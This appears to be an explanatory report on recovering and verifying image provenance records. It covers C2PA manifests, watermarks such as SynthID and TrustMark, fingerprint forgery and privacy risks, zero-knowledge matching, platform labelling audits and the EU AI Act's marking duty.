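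The last two properties are easy to combine. The software ignores the lowest binary digit of every colour value, hashes the rest and signs the hash. It then writes the signature into the digits it ignored. For example, a value of 201 becomes 200 if the signature bit is 0 and stays 201 if the bit is 1. Dropping the lowest binary digit leaves 100 in both cases, so writing the signature doesn't change what was hashed. The verifier reads the signature from the lowest digits, hashes the rest and checks that the signature matches the hash.

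JPEG compression leaves the picture looking the same but destroys the lowest digits and changes the hash. The scheme is in effect a hard binding stored in the pixels, and it fails in the same situations as other hard bindings.

A watermark such as TrustMark would survive compression, but embedding it would change the picture that the signature covers. Fairoze and colleagues get around this by signing a fingerprint of the picture. The watermark carries both the fingerprint *e* and its signature *σ*. To check a picture, the software computes a new fingerprint *e′* and accepts the picture only if

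$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, e, \sigma)=\text{true}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Compare}(e, e')=\text{true}$$

where *pk* is the signer's public key. If someone copies this watermark onto the riot picture, the signature is still valid for *e*, but the riot's own fingerprint should be too different to pass the second test. Fairoze and colleagues prove that the scheme works if its parts do. It survives only the kinds of processing that both the watermark and the fingerprint survive.

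The first practical problem is fitting the signature into the watermark. At a standard level of security, even the most compact signatures considered take 384 bits, which is more than TrustMark can hold, and the watermark must also carry the fingerprint.

Fairoze and colleagues think the scheme can work despite that size, because the watermark can hold a reference to a database that stores the signature and the fingerprint. C2PA's recovery system does essentially the same thing.

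The harder problem is the fingerprint itself. Fairoze and colleagues paired photographs with heavily altered copies and with unrelated images, then measured how often a fingerprint rated a copy as more similar than an unrelated image. A perfect fingerprint would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The best versions of DINOv2 and SSCD scored 0.990 and 0.986. The researchers then changed pixel values by up to 4 levels to make copies score as less similar and unrelated images as more similar. SSCD's score fell to 0.057, so it almost always rated unrelated images as more similar than copies.

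So putting a signature in the watermark wouldn't remove the weakness in C2PA's check, because both are secure only if attackers can't steer the fingerprint. Fairoze and colleagues saw some hope because better-performing networks resisted their attack slightly more, with DINOv2 the most resistant. But in the 2026 benchmark, the two networks best at recognising altered copies were the easiest to forge, although DINOv2 was again harder to forge than SSCD.

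### A valid manifest that contradicts the watermark

Someone can also mislead people without copying a watermark or forging a fingerprint. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, describe an "Integrity Clash", in which an image has a valid manifest that presents it as a person's work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Manifest validators and watermark detectors each check only one of the two, so both checks pass despite the contradiction.

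The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and added a PixelSeal watermark. They then signed the same images with two manifests. The honest one recorded the action "created", gave the source as a generative model and named Stable Diffusion as the software. The misleading one recorded only that a photo editor had edited the image and left out the field for the source type. According to Nemecek and colleagues, this omission is allowed because C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to disclose that an image came from AI.

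They also submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website. With the honest manifest, the site labelled the image AI-generated. With the misleading one, it presented the image as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. In both cases it displayed a warning that the certificate's issuer wasn't recognised, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A forger with access to a trusted signing program wouldn't trigger that warning.

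Their proposed solution is to run both checks and compare the results:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence either way | Sign of AI, but no record |
| Valid manifest | The manifest is the only evidence | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

The researchers tested this rule on 3,500 images: the 500 originals without a watermark, the same 500 with a watermark but no manifest, the two signed versions, and three sets that they compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before adding the misleading manifest. The rule classified every image correctly, which isn't very surprising because the researchers knew which message to expect and required only 75% of its bits to match. Even in the most damaged image, 90% of the bits were still correct. The researchers tested only one watermark, and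 none of the images were real photographs.

The rule could go wrong on real photographs. If a photographer uses an AI tool to brighten the sky, the tool may add its watermark, and a manifest from another program may accurately describe the picture as an edited photograph. The rule would then report a contradiction although nobody has lied. A forger could also trigger a false alarm by adding PixelSeal, which is public, to someone else's signed photograph before it gets a new manifest. A contradiction is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which signal is wrong.

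A watermark that leads to a record can settle more questions than a watermark that only marks an image as AI-generated. If the picture in the example above had carried an identifier, the browser could have fetched the generator's manifest and shown it beside the misleading one. C2PA describes this comparison, but it works only if the browser looks up the watermark even when the file already has a valid manifest.

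### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence each possible set of results deserves. They assume that a company makes and signs an image on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest so that both the watermark and a fingerprint lead to it. The attached manifest may match the file, fail to match or be absent. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give five results, including a service that doesn't respond. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations and give each a confidence level:

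| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest matches the file | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a manifest that matches the file | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a manifest that doesn't match the file | 10 | Low |
| Only the fingerprint matches something in the database | 18 | Lowest |
| No check gives a usable match | 12 | Provenance can't be asserted |

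"Matches" here means that the hard binding passes, so the file is exactly the one the company signed. A readable watermark and a valid signature aren't enough for high confidence.

This puts ordinary recovery in the third row. After a social network has re-encoded the flood picture, the exact check fails even if the browser finds the right manifest and confirms it with a fingerprint. Young and colleagues label this combination "media modified" and rate it low-confidence. They point out that a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

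The second row covers files that have lost only their manifest. Under C2PA's specification, such a file still passes the exact check once the software puts the recovered manifest back, as long as everything else the hash covers is intact.

But in that situation, an exact hash lookup could find the record without a watermark. The watermark is most useful for re-encoded copies, and Microsoft's scheme never assigns those high confidence.

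The ratings seem stricter on fingerprint matches than they need to be. Suppose the watermark service is offline, but a fingerprint search finds a manifest whose hard binding matches the file. Young and colleagues call this only a "possible match", give it the lowest confidence, and ask for human review. Yet the hash test is equally strong however the software found the manifest. Their caution makes more sense if the decoder works and finds no watermark, because an exact copy of a watermarked file should still have one.

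The Integrity Clash exposes a different gap. In the Microsoft scheme, a validator can stop as soon as the attached manifest matches the file. The 60 combinations don't include a file whose attached manifest matches it but whose watermark leads to a different manifest that doesn't. Young and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, but a forger with a valid certificate would create this case. A validator that followed their sequence would rate the forged picture as high-confidence.

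### What the signer vouches for

Even a high-confidence result proves only that a particular signer signed these statements about this exact file. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer and on how well the signing software was protected. Young and colleagues say that Microsoft can confirm the accuracy of its own records if it both generated and signed the image online. They don't extend this to records that a camera or phone signs offline, where an attacker may control the device.

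The signer doesn't necessarily vouch for everything in the manifest, either. C2PA's current format has one list for "created" assertions, which the signer takes responsibility for, and another for "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere. If the user of an image generator enters the caption "High Street, Tuesday morning", the software should list it as gathered. The company's signature shows that nobody has changed the caption since it was signed, but the company doesn't claim that the caption is accurate. A browser that displayed both lists in the same way would make the company appear to vouch for the caption.

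A stolen certificate can make a false record look genuine. In one scenario from the Microsoft report, an attacker removes the manifest and watermark from an AI image, takes a screenshot of it, and signs the screenshot with a certificate stolen from someone's device, adding a statement that a camera took the picture. The signature is mathematically valid, so the reader gets a warning only if somebody has reported the theft and her software has an up-to-date list of trusted signers. Since version 2.3 of the specification, certificates can indicate how secure the signing environment was, which would let a browser treat a record from a phone more cautiously than one from a data centre.

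*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a longer technical study, argues that C2PA is promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. If that is right, it applies even more to a manifest recovered for a re-encoded image, because the link between manifest and image is weaker.

### Making a real photograph look synthetic

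A true record can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. Suppose someone wants the public to dismiss a photograph of police beating a protester. He opens it in an AI editor and removes a piece of litter from the pavement. The software signs an accurate manifest saying that AI modified the picture and adds its watermark. He then posts this version and cites the AI label as proof that the beating never happened.

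The problem here is how much of the record the reader sees, and better cryptography wouldn't help because nobody has forged anything. A tool that reads only the watermark might report that the picture is AI-generated or modified. A tool that displays the full manifest could show a thumbnail of the original photograph and mark the area that changed, and the reader would see that the AI had removed some litter. Young and colleagues therefore want checking tools to show where edits were made, and social networks to preserve that information.

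The attacker can also feed the photograph into a generator and ask for a nearly identical picture. Detectors will correctly identify the new picture as synthetic, and he can use that result to cast doubt on the original. In this case the manifest may contain no record of the photograph.

A stored record of the original would be a good defense against both attacks. If the photographer's camera signed the picture and she registered the manifest, a fingerprint search on the edited version might find that manifest, dated before the AI edit. Young and colleagues suggest a shared system of manifest repositories partly for this purpose. This defense would help only photographers who had registered their pictures beforehand, and the search result would again be low-confidence.

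### Should readers see uncertain matches?

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that any tool showing weaker ones clearly separate them. They make exceptions for forensic investigators, and for audiences such as journalists and human-rights groups, who treat a match as one piece of evidence among several.

One good reason for this is that many readers would probably take a company's name beside a picture as confirmation, even with a disclaimer. Showing uncertain matches to the public also rewards spoofing, since a copied watermark has little effect if no browser displays the record it leads to.

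But the rule would hide nearly every record recovered from social media, where readers need a lookup most. It could also hide the record that would help the man who removed the litter. After a platform re-encoded his version, a public watermark detector might still report AI involvement, which would mislead readers because the browser had withheld the manifest showing how trivial the edit was.

Kazempourradi and colleagues take a position between these two. They say software should present a match as a pointer to a candidate manifest that someone still has to confirm, never as evidence that the picture is authentic. For a record found through a watermark and supported by a fingerprint, this seems better than showing nothing. The browser could display the manifest's thumbnail next to the picture, state that the file has changed since the company signed it, and let the reader compare the two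 images. It shouldn't put a label like "AI-generated" or "verified photo" on the picture itself, because the exact check has failed. Matches based on a fingerprint alone are weaker, and a browser could reasonably show them only to readers who ask.

How readers would respond to such a display is unknown. Young and colleagues leave user studies to later work, and they note that platforms already present provenance information in very different ways. They also expect hiding uncertain results to do more harm as signed records become more common, because people may start to distrust any picture without one. The harm would fall on people such as someone who filmed an atrocity on a phone that doesn't sign its recordings.

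## What do recoverable records reveal about the people who make images?

Some people remove metadata on purpose. A photojournalist in a conflict zone may delete the location from a picture to protect the people in it, and someone who posts satire under a false name may delete the whole manifest. If a repository holds a copy of the deleted data and the picture's watermark or hash still matches it, a lookup can restore what they removed. The software can't distinguish a manifest stripped by a platform from one removed by the picture's owner, because the picture looks the same either way.

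The recovered record may also contain information its owner has forgotten. It includes the signer's certificate and often the time of signing and a list of edits. If the photojournalist cropped a bystander out of the picture, the thumbnail in an older manifest may still show him. According to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, exposing a signer's identity can lead to retaliation, coercion or unwanted tracking. Microsoft Research is working on ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously, but even then a picture isn't anonymous if the company that issued its identifier can link that identifier to an account.

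### The identifier in Microsoft Paint's images

In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, the software engineer Xusheng Li (2026) examined the code of Paint, Windows' built-in image editor. On some newer computers, Paint generates images on the machine itself, but it still sends the prompt to a Microsoft server first. The server checks the prompt for harmful content and returns a moderated version with a 16-byte identifier called a GUID, which Paint hides in the pixels of the finished image.

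The 144-bit hidden message consists of a fixed byte, the GUID and a one-byte checksum, and Paint writes every bit in at least three places. Turning off Paint's visible Copilot logo does not affect the invisible mark. If the marking fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the image, whereas Microsoft's Photos app returns the image anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

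According to CyberInsider, Paint also writes the GUID into the image's C2PA manifest under the name of Microsoft's InvisMark algorithm. In *InvisMark*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed that watermark to carry identifiers of this length so that software could use them to find an image's record in a database. A soft binding ordinarily puts the same identifier in the pixels and in the signed record.

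A stranger who reads the GUID learns nothing about the person who made the picture. CyberInsider notes that the GUID appears to be unique to one generation, so two pictures by the same person would have unrelated GUIDs. Microsoft is in a different position because its server issued the GUID. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* says that users have to sign in with a Microsoft account and that the company collects device and user identifiers, along with prompts, to prevent and monitor abuse, but doesn't store the generated images. For Photos, Microsoft says it collects data about the prompts and how the app and its models responded.

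If Microsoft stores the GUID with this information, it can trace a picture found online to the account that made it, but whether it does so is unknown. The help pages for Image Creator and Photos don't mention the identifier in the pixels, who can look it up, or how long the prompts and account data are kept. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) calls the GUID a "per user tracking tag", which goes further than the evidence, because Li's analysis covers what the server sends to Paint and can't show what Microsoft keeps. Office Watch also reports that Paint sends the previous prompt's identifier with each new request, which allows Microsoft to connect consecutive prompts even without an account name.

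Other companies could trace their users in the same way. Recovery needs a different identifier for every image, and whoever issues the identifiers can log who received each one. Young and colleagues classify decoders as private (usable only by a small group, such as employees), restricted (licensed to trusted parties) or public. But a user's anonymity depends less on who can use the decoder than on who can see the issuer's logs. A company could keep the manifest for recovery and delete its link to the account, but users have no way to check whether the link has been deleted.

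### What a lookup tells the repository

Looking up a picture also reveals something about the person doing it. Her query gives the lookup service a key to the picture, the time of the request and her network address. The access token identifies her software rather than her, but the address may point to her home or employer.

Looking up an image's watermark could expose a journalist's source. Suppose a ministry gives ten officials copies of the same photograph, each with a different watermark, and one of them passes a copy to a reporter. If the reporter's browser looks up the watermark in the ministry's repository, the ministry learns which official's copy leaked and that someone at the newspaper's network address has it, before the newspaper publishes anything.

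How much the repository learns depends on what the software sends:

| Sent to the repository | If the repository has the record | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which picture the reader has | A number with no obvious meaning |
| Fingerprint | Which picture, and roughly how much it has changed | A rough description of the picture |
| Whole image | The reader's exact copy, including any edits | The picture itself |

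The last column matters most because most pictures people see have no record. Uploading a whole image could give the repository a family photograph or a screenshot of someone's messages. A fingerprint reveals less, but the operator can keep it and compare it with other pictures later. Fingerprint searches also produce many more queries than watermark lookups. If the browser queries five repositories, all five operators can see what it searched for.

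A repository could accept partial identifiers, so that a lookup wouldn't show exactly which record a reader wanted. If it held a billion random identifiers and the browser sent only the first 20 bits of one, about 950 entries would match, and the browser could pick out the right one. None of the three queries in C2PA's interface works this way. Even if one did, downloading the manifest would still reveal which entry the reader was looking for. A relay that forwards requests from many readers would hide their addresses, but they would have to trust its operator.

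### Rebuilding a picture from its fingerprint

A fingerprint can reveal roughly what a picture looks like, even though PDQ's 256 bits are too few to contain a photograph. Someone can train a neural network on millions of pictures and their fingerprints until it learns what kind of picture usually produces a given fingerprint. The network then fills in the missing detail with plausible guesses. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that rebuilt recognisable images from the codes of PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, a perceptual hash developed by Apple.

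In one inversion test, researchers rebuilt recognisable thumbnails from the kind of fingerprints published in manifests. At best, 1.9% of the rebuilt images could be matched to their original among 5,000 candidates, which is low but well above the 0.02% expected from random guessing. A rebuilt image can also reveal the general scene even when it can't be matched to the exact photograph.

A fingerprint reveals some information about the picture it was made from. This matters when the owner has withheld that picture, but hardly matters when the picture is already public. For example, a news agency might register photographs it hasn't published yet, or a manifest might include the fingerprint of the version from before someone cropped out a face. A repository that receives only fingerprints also still receives some information about what its users are looking at.

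### Fingerprints with a secret key

One remedy is to scramble the fingerprint with a secret key. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with the shortened version of DINOv2 described earlier, whose random matrix acts as the key if the operator keeps it secret. Each bit records whether a particular weighted sum of the descriptor's numbers was positive. Someone without the matrix doesn't know the weights, so they can't use the bits to rebuild the picture directly.

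At the benchmark's strict threshold, the keyed fingerprint identified 51.9% of the altered copies, about nine percentage points less than the full descriptor but slightly more than PDQ, which is the same size as the keyed fingerprint. Using the keyed fingerprint therefore avoids publishing a description of every picture, with a fairly small loss in matches.

The larger drawback is for the reader. Her browser doesn't have the key, so it can't compute the fingerprint or compare it with the one in the manifest. It has to send the operator the image or the unscrambled descriptor, so the key protects the picture's owner but reduces the reader's privacy.

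The key may not stay secret either, if the operator uses it for every picture and publishes the resulting fingerprints in manifests. An attacker could collect public pictures, compute their ordinary DINOv2 descriptors and compare them with the published bits. Each bit depends on only 384 secret numbers, so tens of thousands of examples would probably be enough to estimate the matrix well. An operator can avoid this by keeping the keyed fingerprint in a private index instead of the manifest, but readers then can't check the match themselves.

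### Proving a match without showing the fingerprint

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes using a zero-knowledge proof to let a reader check whether the picture on her screen matches a registered one. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. For example, a person could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Here the secret is the registered picture's fingerprint, and the statement is that it is close to the fingerprint of the picture on the reader's screen.

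Suppose the browser has read the flood picture's watermark and fetched the manifest. It computes the picture's fingerprint *q* and sends it to the company that signed the manifest, or to a service acting for that company. The service holds the stored fingerprint *r*. It creates a proof that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}(q_i-r_i)^2\le R^2$$

where *D* is the number of entries in each fingerprint and *R* is the largest distance that still counts as a match. The software multiplies every entry by 1,000 and discards the remaining decimals, because the proof system works with whole numbers. If *q* is (0.6, 0.8) and *r* is (0.8, 0.6), the sum is 200² + 200² = 80,000. With *R* at 0.4, the limit is 400² = 160,000, so the fingerprints match. The browser checks the proof and learns that the distance is within the limit, but doesn't see *r*.

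On a laptop, creating a proof took about 2.3 seconds for fingerprints with 256 entries and 6.3 seconds for those with 512. Checking a proof took roughly a quarter of a second, and each proof was 768 bytes. A reader could wait that long for one picture, but a million lookups at 6.3 seconds each would take the laptop 73 days. The service can't prepare the proofs in advance because each depends on the reader's copy of the picture.

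Awan and Collomosse tested the comparison on 1,000 photographs from Flickr. They made 5,000 genuine copies with mild changes, such as JPEG compression or a 5% crop, and 2,000 forgeries by giving photographs the watermark identifiers of other photographs. They set *R* slightly above the largest distance they measured for a genuine copy, which guaranteed that all the genuine copies would pass. With SSCD as the fingerprint, the check rejected every forgery. It rejected 99.7% with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and only 20.9% with a general image classifier. None of these forgeries imitated the target's fingerprint, an attack that SSCD handled badly in the benchmark. Hiding *r* makes that attack harder only if the forger has no copy of the original picture.

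The version of the scheme that the researchers timed proves only that the service knows some fingerprint close to *q*. A dishonest service could always pass by using *q* itself, which is at distance zero. The paper's general definition prevents this by tying the secret to a commitment, a value published beforehand that fixes the secret without revealing it. The timed version omits this step, and adding it would make the proofs slower. Without it, the reader has to trust the service to use the right fingerprint, so she learns no more from the proof than she would from a plain "yes".

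The scheme also does not protect the privacy of the person checking a picture. The fingerprint *q* is a public input to the proof, so the service receives it for every picture she checks.

### What redaction removes, and what it leaves

C2PA lets people remove sensitive details from a signed record. Awan and Collomosse give the example of a photojournalist whose camera records her location and who asks her publisher to remove it before publication. The publisher's software deletes the location assertion but leaves its hash in the signed claim. The signature remains valid because it covers the claim, which hasn't changed, and anyone can see that the manifest once contained another assertion.

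Redaction doesn't hide who signed the picture, because the certificate isn't an assertion and so remains. The hash of the redacted assertion also remains, and it can be used to work out what was removed. If the assertion contained only coordinates to the nearest metre, and someone knew the picture's maker had been in a certain city 20 kilometres across, a computer could hash all 400 million possible locations within minutes and find the match. Including some random data in the assertion prevents this kind of guessing.

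Removing the location also stops the reader from confirming that the picture comes from the right country. Awan and Collomosse therefore suggest replacing the deleted assertion with a zero-knowledge proof that the camera was within a given distance of a public landmark. Creating the proof took 0.64 seconds, and at the scale of a city, the approximated distance was almost always accurate to within 36 metres. However, they warn against a service that will prove any distance on request, because someone could ask about one place after another and narrow the location down until it was no longer private.

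Redaction changes only the copy of the manifest that the software is editing. If the photojournalist's camera app uploaded the original manifest when she took the picture, the repository still has the location, and the watermark in the published picture may lead to it. The publisher can ask the repository to replace its copy but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the repository also indexed the picture's fingerprint, deleting the fingerprint from the manifest doesn't delete it from the index. A photographer whose safety depends on a detail needs to leave it out before anyone registers the manifest.

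## Who runs these systems today, and what do laws require?

As of late 2026, whether a reader can recover a stripped manifest depends largely on which company's software made the image. Adobe and Digimarc run services that can return the whole manifest. The better-known public tools, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, report only the signals they still detect in the file.

| Company | Signals it uses | What a reader can learn from a stripped image |
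|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Manifest, fingerprint, TrustMark | The full manifest, if Adobe has stored it |
| Digimarc | Manifest, its own watermark | The full manifest, if the customer has stored it |
| Microsoft | Manifest, identifier watermark in Paint | Unclear |
| Google | Manifest, SynthID | That a participating company's AI made or edited it |
| OpenAI | Manifest, SynthID | That OpenAI's tools processed it |
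| Meta | Content Seal watermark | That Meta's tools made it |
| TikTok and its owner ByteDance | Manifest, invisible watermark | That ByteDance's tools made or edited it |

### Services that return the manifest

Adobe's service is the closest to the lookup described earlier for the flood picture. In Adobe's example, a program reads the TrustMark identifier, then uploads the image with the identifier as a hint. This is a query by content, so Adobe receives the whole picture even though the program has already read the identifier. The server replies with the manifest's identifier and the address of the service that holds the manifest, which the program downloads. The reader can also view the record on Adobe's Content Authenticity website.

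A third-party browser would need an access key from Adobe and several technical details to use this service. Adobe's example uses TrustMark's P variant in the mode that corrects four flipped bits. The program writes the payload as a string of 68 zeros and ones, adds the prefix "2*" and converts the result to base64.

Collomosse and Parsons reported in 2024 that Adobe fingerprints Firefly's images for recovery, so a Firefly image may well be in Adobe's index. But the instructions don't mention Firefly, so a reader can't assume that the image also carries a TrustMark watermark.

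Digimarc sells a similar service to organisations that publish images. Its watermark links each image to a manifest stored online, and it offers a Chrome extension that reads Content Credentials. One customer, the US Embassy in Conakry, Guinea, adds Content Credentials to all the images it shares on social media. Digimarc says its links survive "all common modifications", which is a strong claim given that TrustMark-Q, one of the best watermarks in the October benchmark, failed after tight crops.

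Microsoft attaches manifests to its AI images, and Paint also hides an identifier that Microsoft may be able to trace to a user. Young and colleagues recommend using this kind of watermark to recover manifests. It's unclear whether anyone outside Microsoft can use Paint's identifier to recover them.

### How SynthID works

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 and had used it to mark more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). Like TrustMark, SynthID adds its watermark after an image has been generated. Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID, chose this approach so that one embedder could work with all of Google's current and future image generators.

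SynthID's decoder scores each picture for whether a watermark is present and separately reads a payload, so it can recognise a watermark even if the payload is too damaged to read. SynthID-O, the version available to partner companies, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. That is more than twice as many as TrustMark's 61-bit mode and enough to give every image its own key. Gowal and colleagues say the payload lets one system serve different generators, users and customers, but Google's public detector does not use the payload to fetch a manifest.

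To decide whether a score is high enough, the software compares it with the scores of pictures that Google knows to be unmarked. If there are *n* of these, it calculates

$$\rho_0(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least } f(x)}{n+1}$$

where *f(x)* is the score of the picture in question. Suppose Google uses 9,999 unmarked pictures and four of them score at least as high as the flood picture. The result is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If Google tolerates false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, the flood picture passes. The software does a matching calculation with pictures that it knows to be marked, and if the two results don't point clearly the same way, it can decline to give a verdict.

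Unlike the earlier calculations for TrustMark and PixelSeal, this method doesn't assume that the bits from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses. Its guarantee requires the comparison pictures to resemble the ones people submit, but Google can replace the comparison pictures without retraining the decoder.

Gowal and colleagues also tried to make the watermark hard to copy. They trained the embedder to fit each watermark to its picture, so that a watermark copied from the flood picture should fail on a photograph of a football match. For more protection, they suggest also checking the picture against a database of fingerprints. They warn that such a database is costly and returns more false matches as it grows, so an operator may have to delete old fingerprints. The operator could then no longer check the pictures those fingerprints came from against the database.

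In Google's tests, SynthID-O's decoder detected 99.72% of watermarks under the worst versions of 30 common alterations, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The next best method detected 83.37%. When the researchers combined several alterations at full strength, the rates fell to 98.06% and 55.96%. These rates only cover detecting a watermark, but a lookup would need its exact payload.

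### The public detectors

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in the first week of October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) gives the date as 6 October, while Google's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), is dated 7 October. Testers had been using the site since 2025.

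A user signs in, uploads a file and gets either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". The site recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Apple will follow soon. Nvidia's inclusion may matter little for still images, because the partnership announced in Google's *SynthID Detector* in 2025 covered videos from Nvidia's Cosmos service.

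According to Google, a SynthID watermark can mean that AI generated a file or only edited it. Simons (2026) therefore goes too far in writing, in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that the watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

According to Rijo, Google limits how many files a person can check per day and forbids bulk checks by software. These rules make it harder to test thousands of attempts at removing a watermark, but they rule out a browser that checks every picture on a page. Google deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a "media signature" of each one for 24 hours.

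OpenAI has added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its API since May 2026, in addition to C2PA manifests. It launched its own checking tool at the same time and opened it to other companies' software in July. The tool looks for both signals but is designed to recognise only images from OpenAI's products. If the flood picture came from ChatGPT and a platform stripped its manifest, a reader could get a positive result from both Google's site and OpenAI's, but neither would return the manifest.

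Meta and TikTok launched similar tools in summer 2026. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reviewed them along with the older ones. Meta's detector looks for the company's watermark, Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that the detector missed some of Meta's AI images after cropping, and Meta replied that heavy crops can destroy the signal. TikTok's tool recognises content from ByteDance's apps. When EBU photographed a screen showing a Google AI image, SynthID's detector did not flag the photo.

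### What platforms do with the signals

In the September 2026 audit described earlier, Rijsbosch and colleagues also recorded which uploads the platforms labelled as AI-generated. They made 59 uploads from 17 images and videos, and 36 of the uploads had a label after 24 hours.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | How the platform says it detects AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Signals from Meta's AI tools and industry-standard signals |
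| TikTok | 10 of 17 | TikTok's AI effects and C2PA metadata |
| X | 7 of 17 | Doesn't say |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata and an internal system |

Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable signals, so most of the missing labels weren't due to missing data. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it didn't label the ChatGPT image, which had a valid manifest and a SynthID watermark. YouTube did label a Luma-generated video that had only a visible mark. Its internal system may have detected the mark or classified the video as synthetic.

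With so few files, one or two results can change a platform's percentage a lot. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test from 2026 in which Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads, compared with 82% in their own test. The two tests used different generators, so the difference doesn't prove that Instagram has improved that much.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts in late August and examined 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the researchers judged to be deepfakes on sensitive subjects such as war and elections.

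A label gives the reader less information than the manifest would, and the platforms mostly discard the manifest. Apart from the C2PA data that TikTok adds itself, the researchers found C2PA data only in some files downloaded from YouTube. According to IPTC (2026), LinkedIn goes further by showing an icon on images with valid Content Credentials and letting users see who signed the image and how it was made.

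IPTC advises news publishers to check their own systems too, because the software that stores and delivers a website's images often strips manifests before the images reach a social network. Publishers can usually change this setting. If the website creates several sizes of each picture, IPTC wants the publisher to sign every size so that each has a working hard binding. It recommends soft bindings when the publisher can't prevent stripping.

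None of the four platforms in the audit says it uses a watermark or fingerprint to look up a missing manifest. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest, that describe looking for signals added when AI content is made, but the signals it lists are metadata marks and Content Credentials. Platforms disclose little about their methods, so some may run lookups without saying so. The upload test couldn't reveal this because the researchers posted the files with their metadata intact. Posting copies with only a watermark left would be more informative.

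### One unknown picture and 53 algorithms

C2PA's list of approved algorithms had 53 entries in September 2026, 44 of them for watermarks. The other nine are fingerprints, and all except ISCC and the cryptographic hash are proprietary services, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. A browser can use one of these services only through the company that runs it.

A reader who finds the flood picture without its metadata doesn't know which company to ask. She can upload it to Google's site, then to OpenAI's, Meta's and TikTok's, and then try Adobe's lookup. A negative result rules out very little, and each upload gives another company a copy. Even if she tries them all, the picture may have come from a generator none of them covers.

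Automating these checks would save her time but would make false alarms more common. Suppose her browser runs 20 image decoders and each wrongly reports a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 2\%$$

If every decoder had the 2.71% rate that the benchmark measured for TrustMark-Q, the chance would be 42%. The browser could discard most of these false detections by checking that each key leads to a manifest, but it can't do that for a watermark that only marks an image as AI-generated.

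As other companies adopt SynthID, people checking images need fewer tools, since Google's site now covers OpenAI's images too. But they also depend more on Google, which runs the detector and limits how many checks they can make. An open standard for lookups doesn't help much if the companies with the most images offer only detection. Signed metadata isn't fully standardised either. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes a less common alternative to C2PA called SEAL.

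### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the cost and the state of the art. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

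The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act requires that software can detect an image's AI origin, but it doesn't prescribe a technique or a minimum success rate. Its introduction mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as possible solutions. A company can therefore comply without making manifests recoverable. If the flood picture loses its manifest but keeps its SynthID watermark, a detector can still identify it as AI-generated, although the rest of the record is gone.

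A voluntary code of practice gives companies more detailed guidance. The first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, concluded that no single technique was good enough and called for several layers. Companies would add signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and keep fingerprints or logs of their output where these fell short. They would also offer a free way to check whether content came from their systems. The draft doesn't settle what signatories have to do now, but OpenAI's approach to images also combines metadata, a watermark and a public checking tool. OpenAI cites its commitments under the code as a reason for extending its provenance signals to text.

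Fingerprints and logs could support recovery if companies linked them to stored manifests. A company could also use them only to answer yes or no when asked whether it made a picture, but that answer would not tell a reader what happened to the picture.

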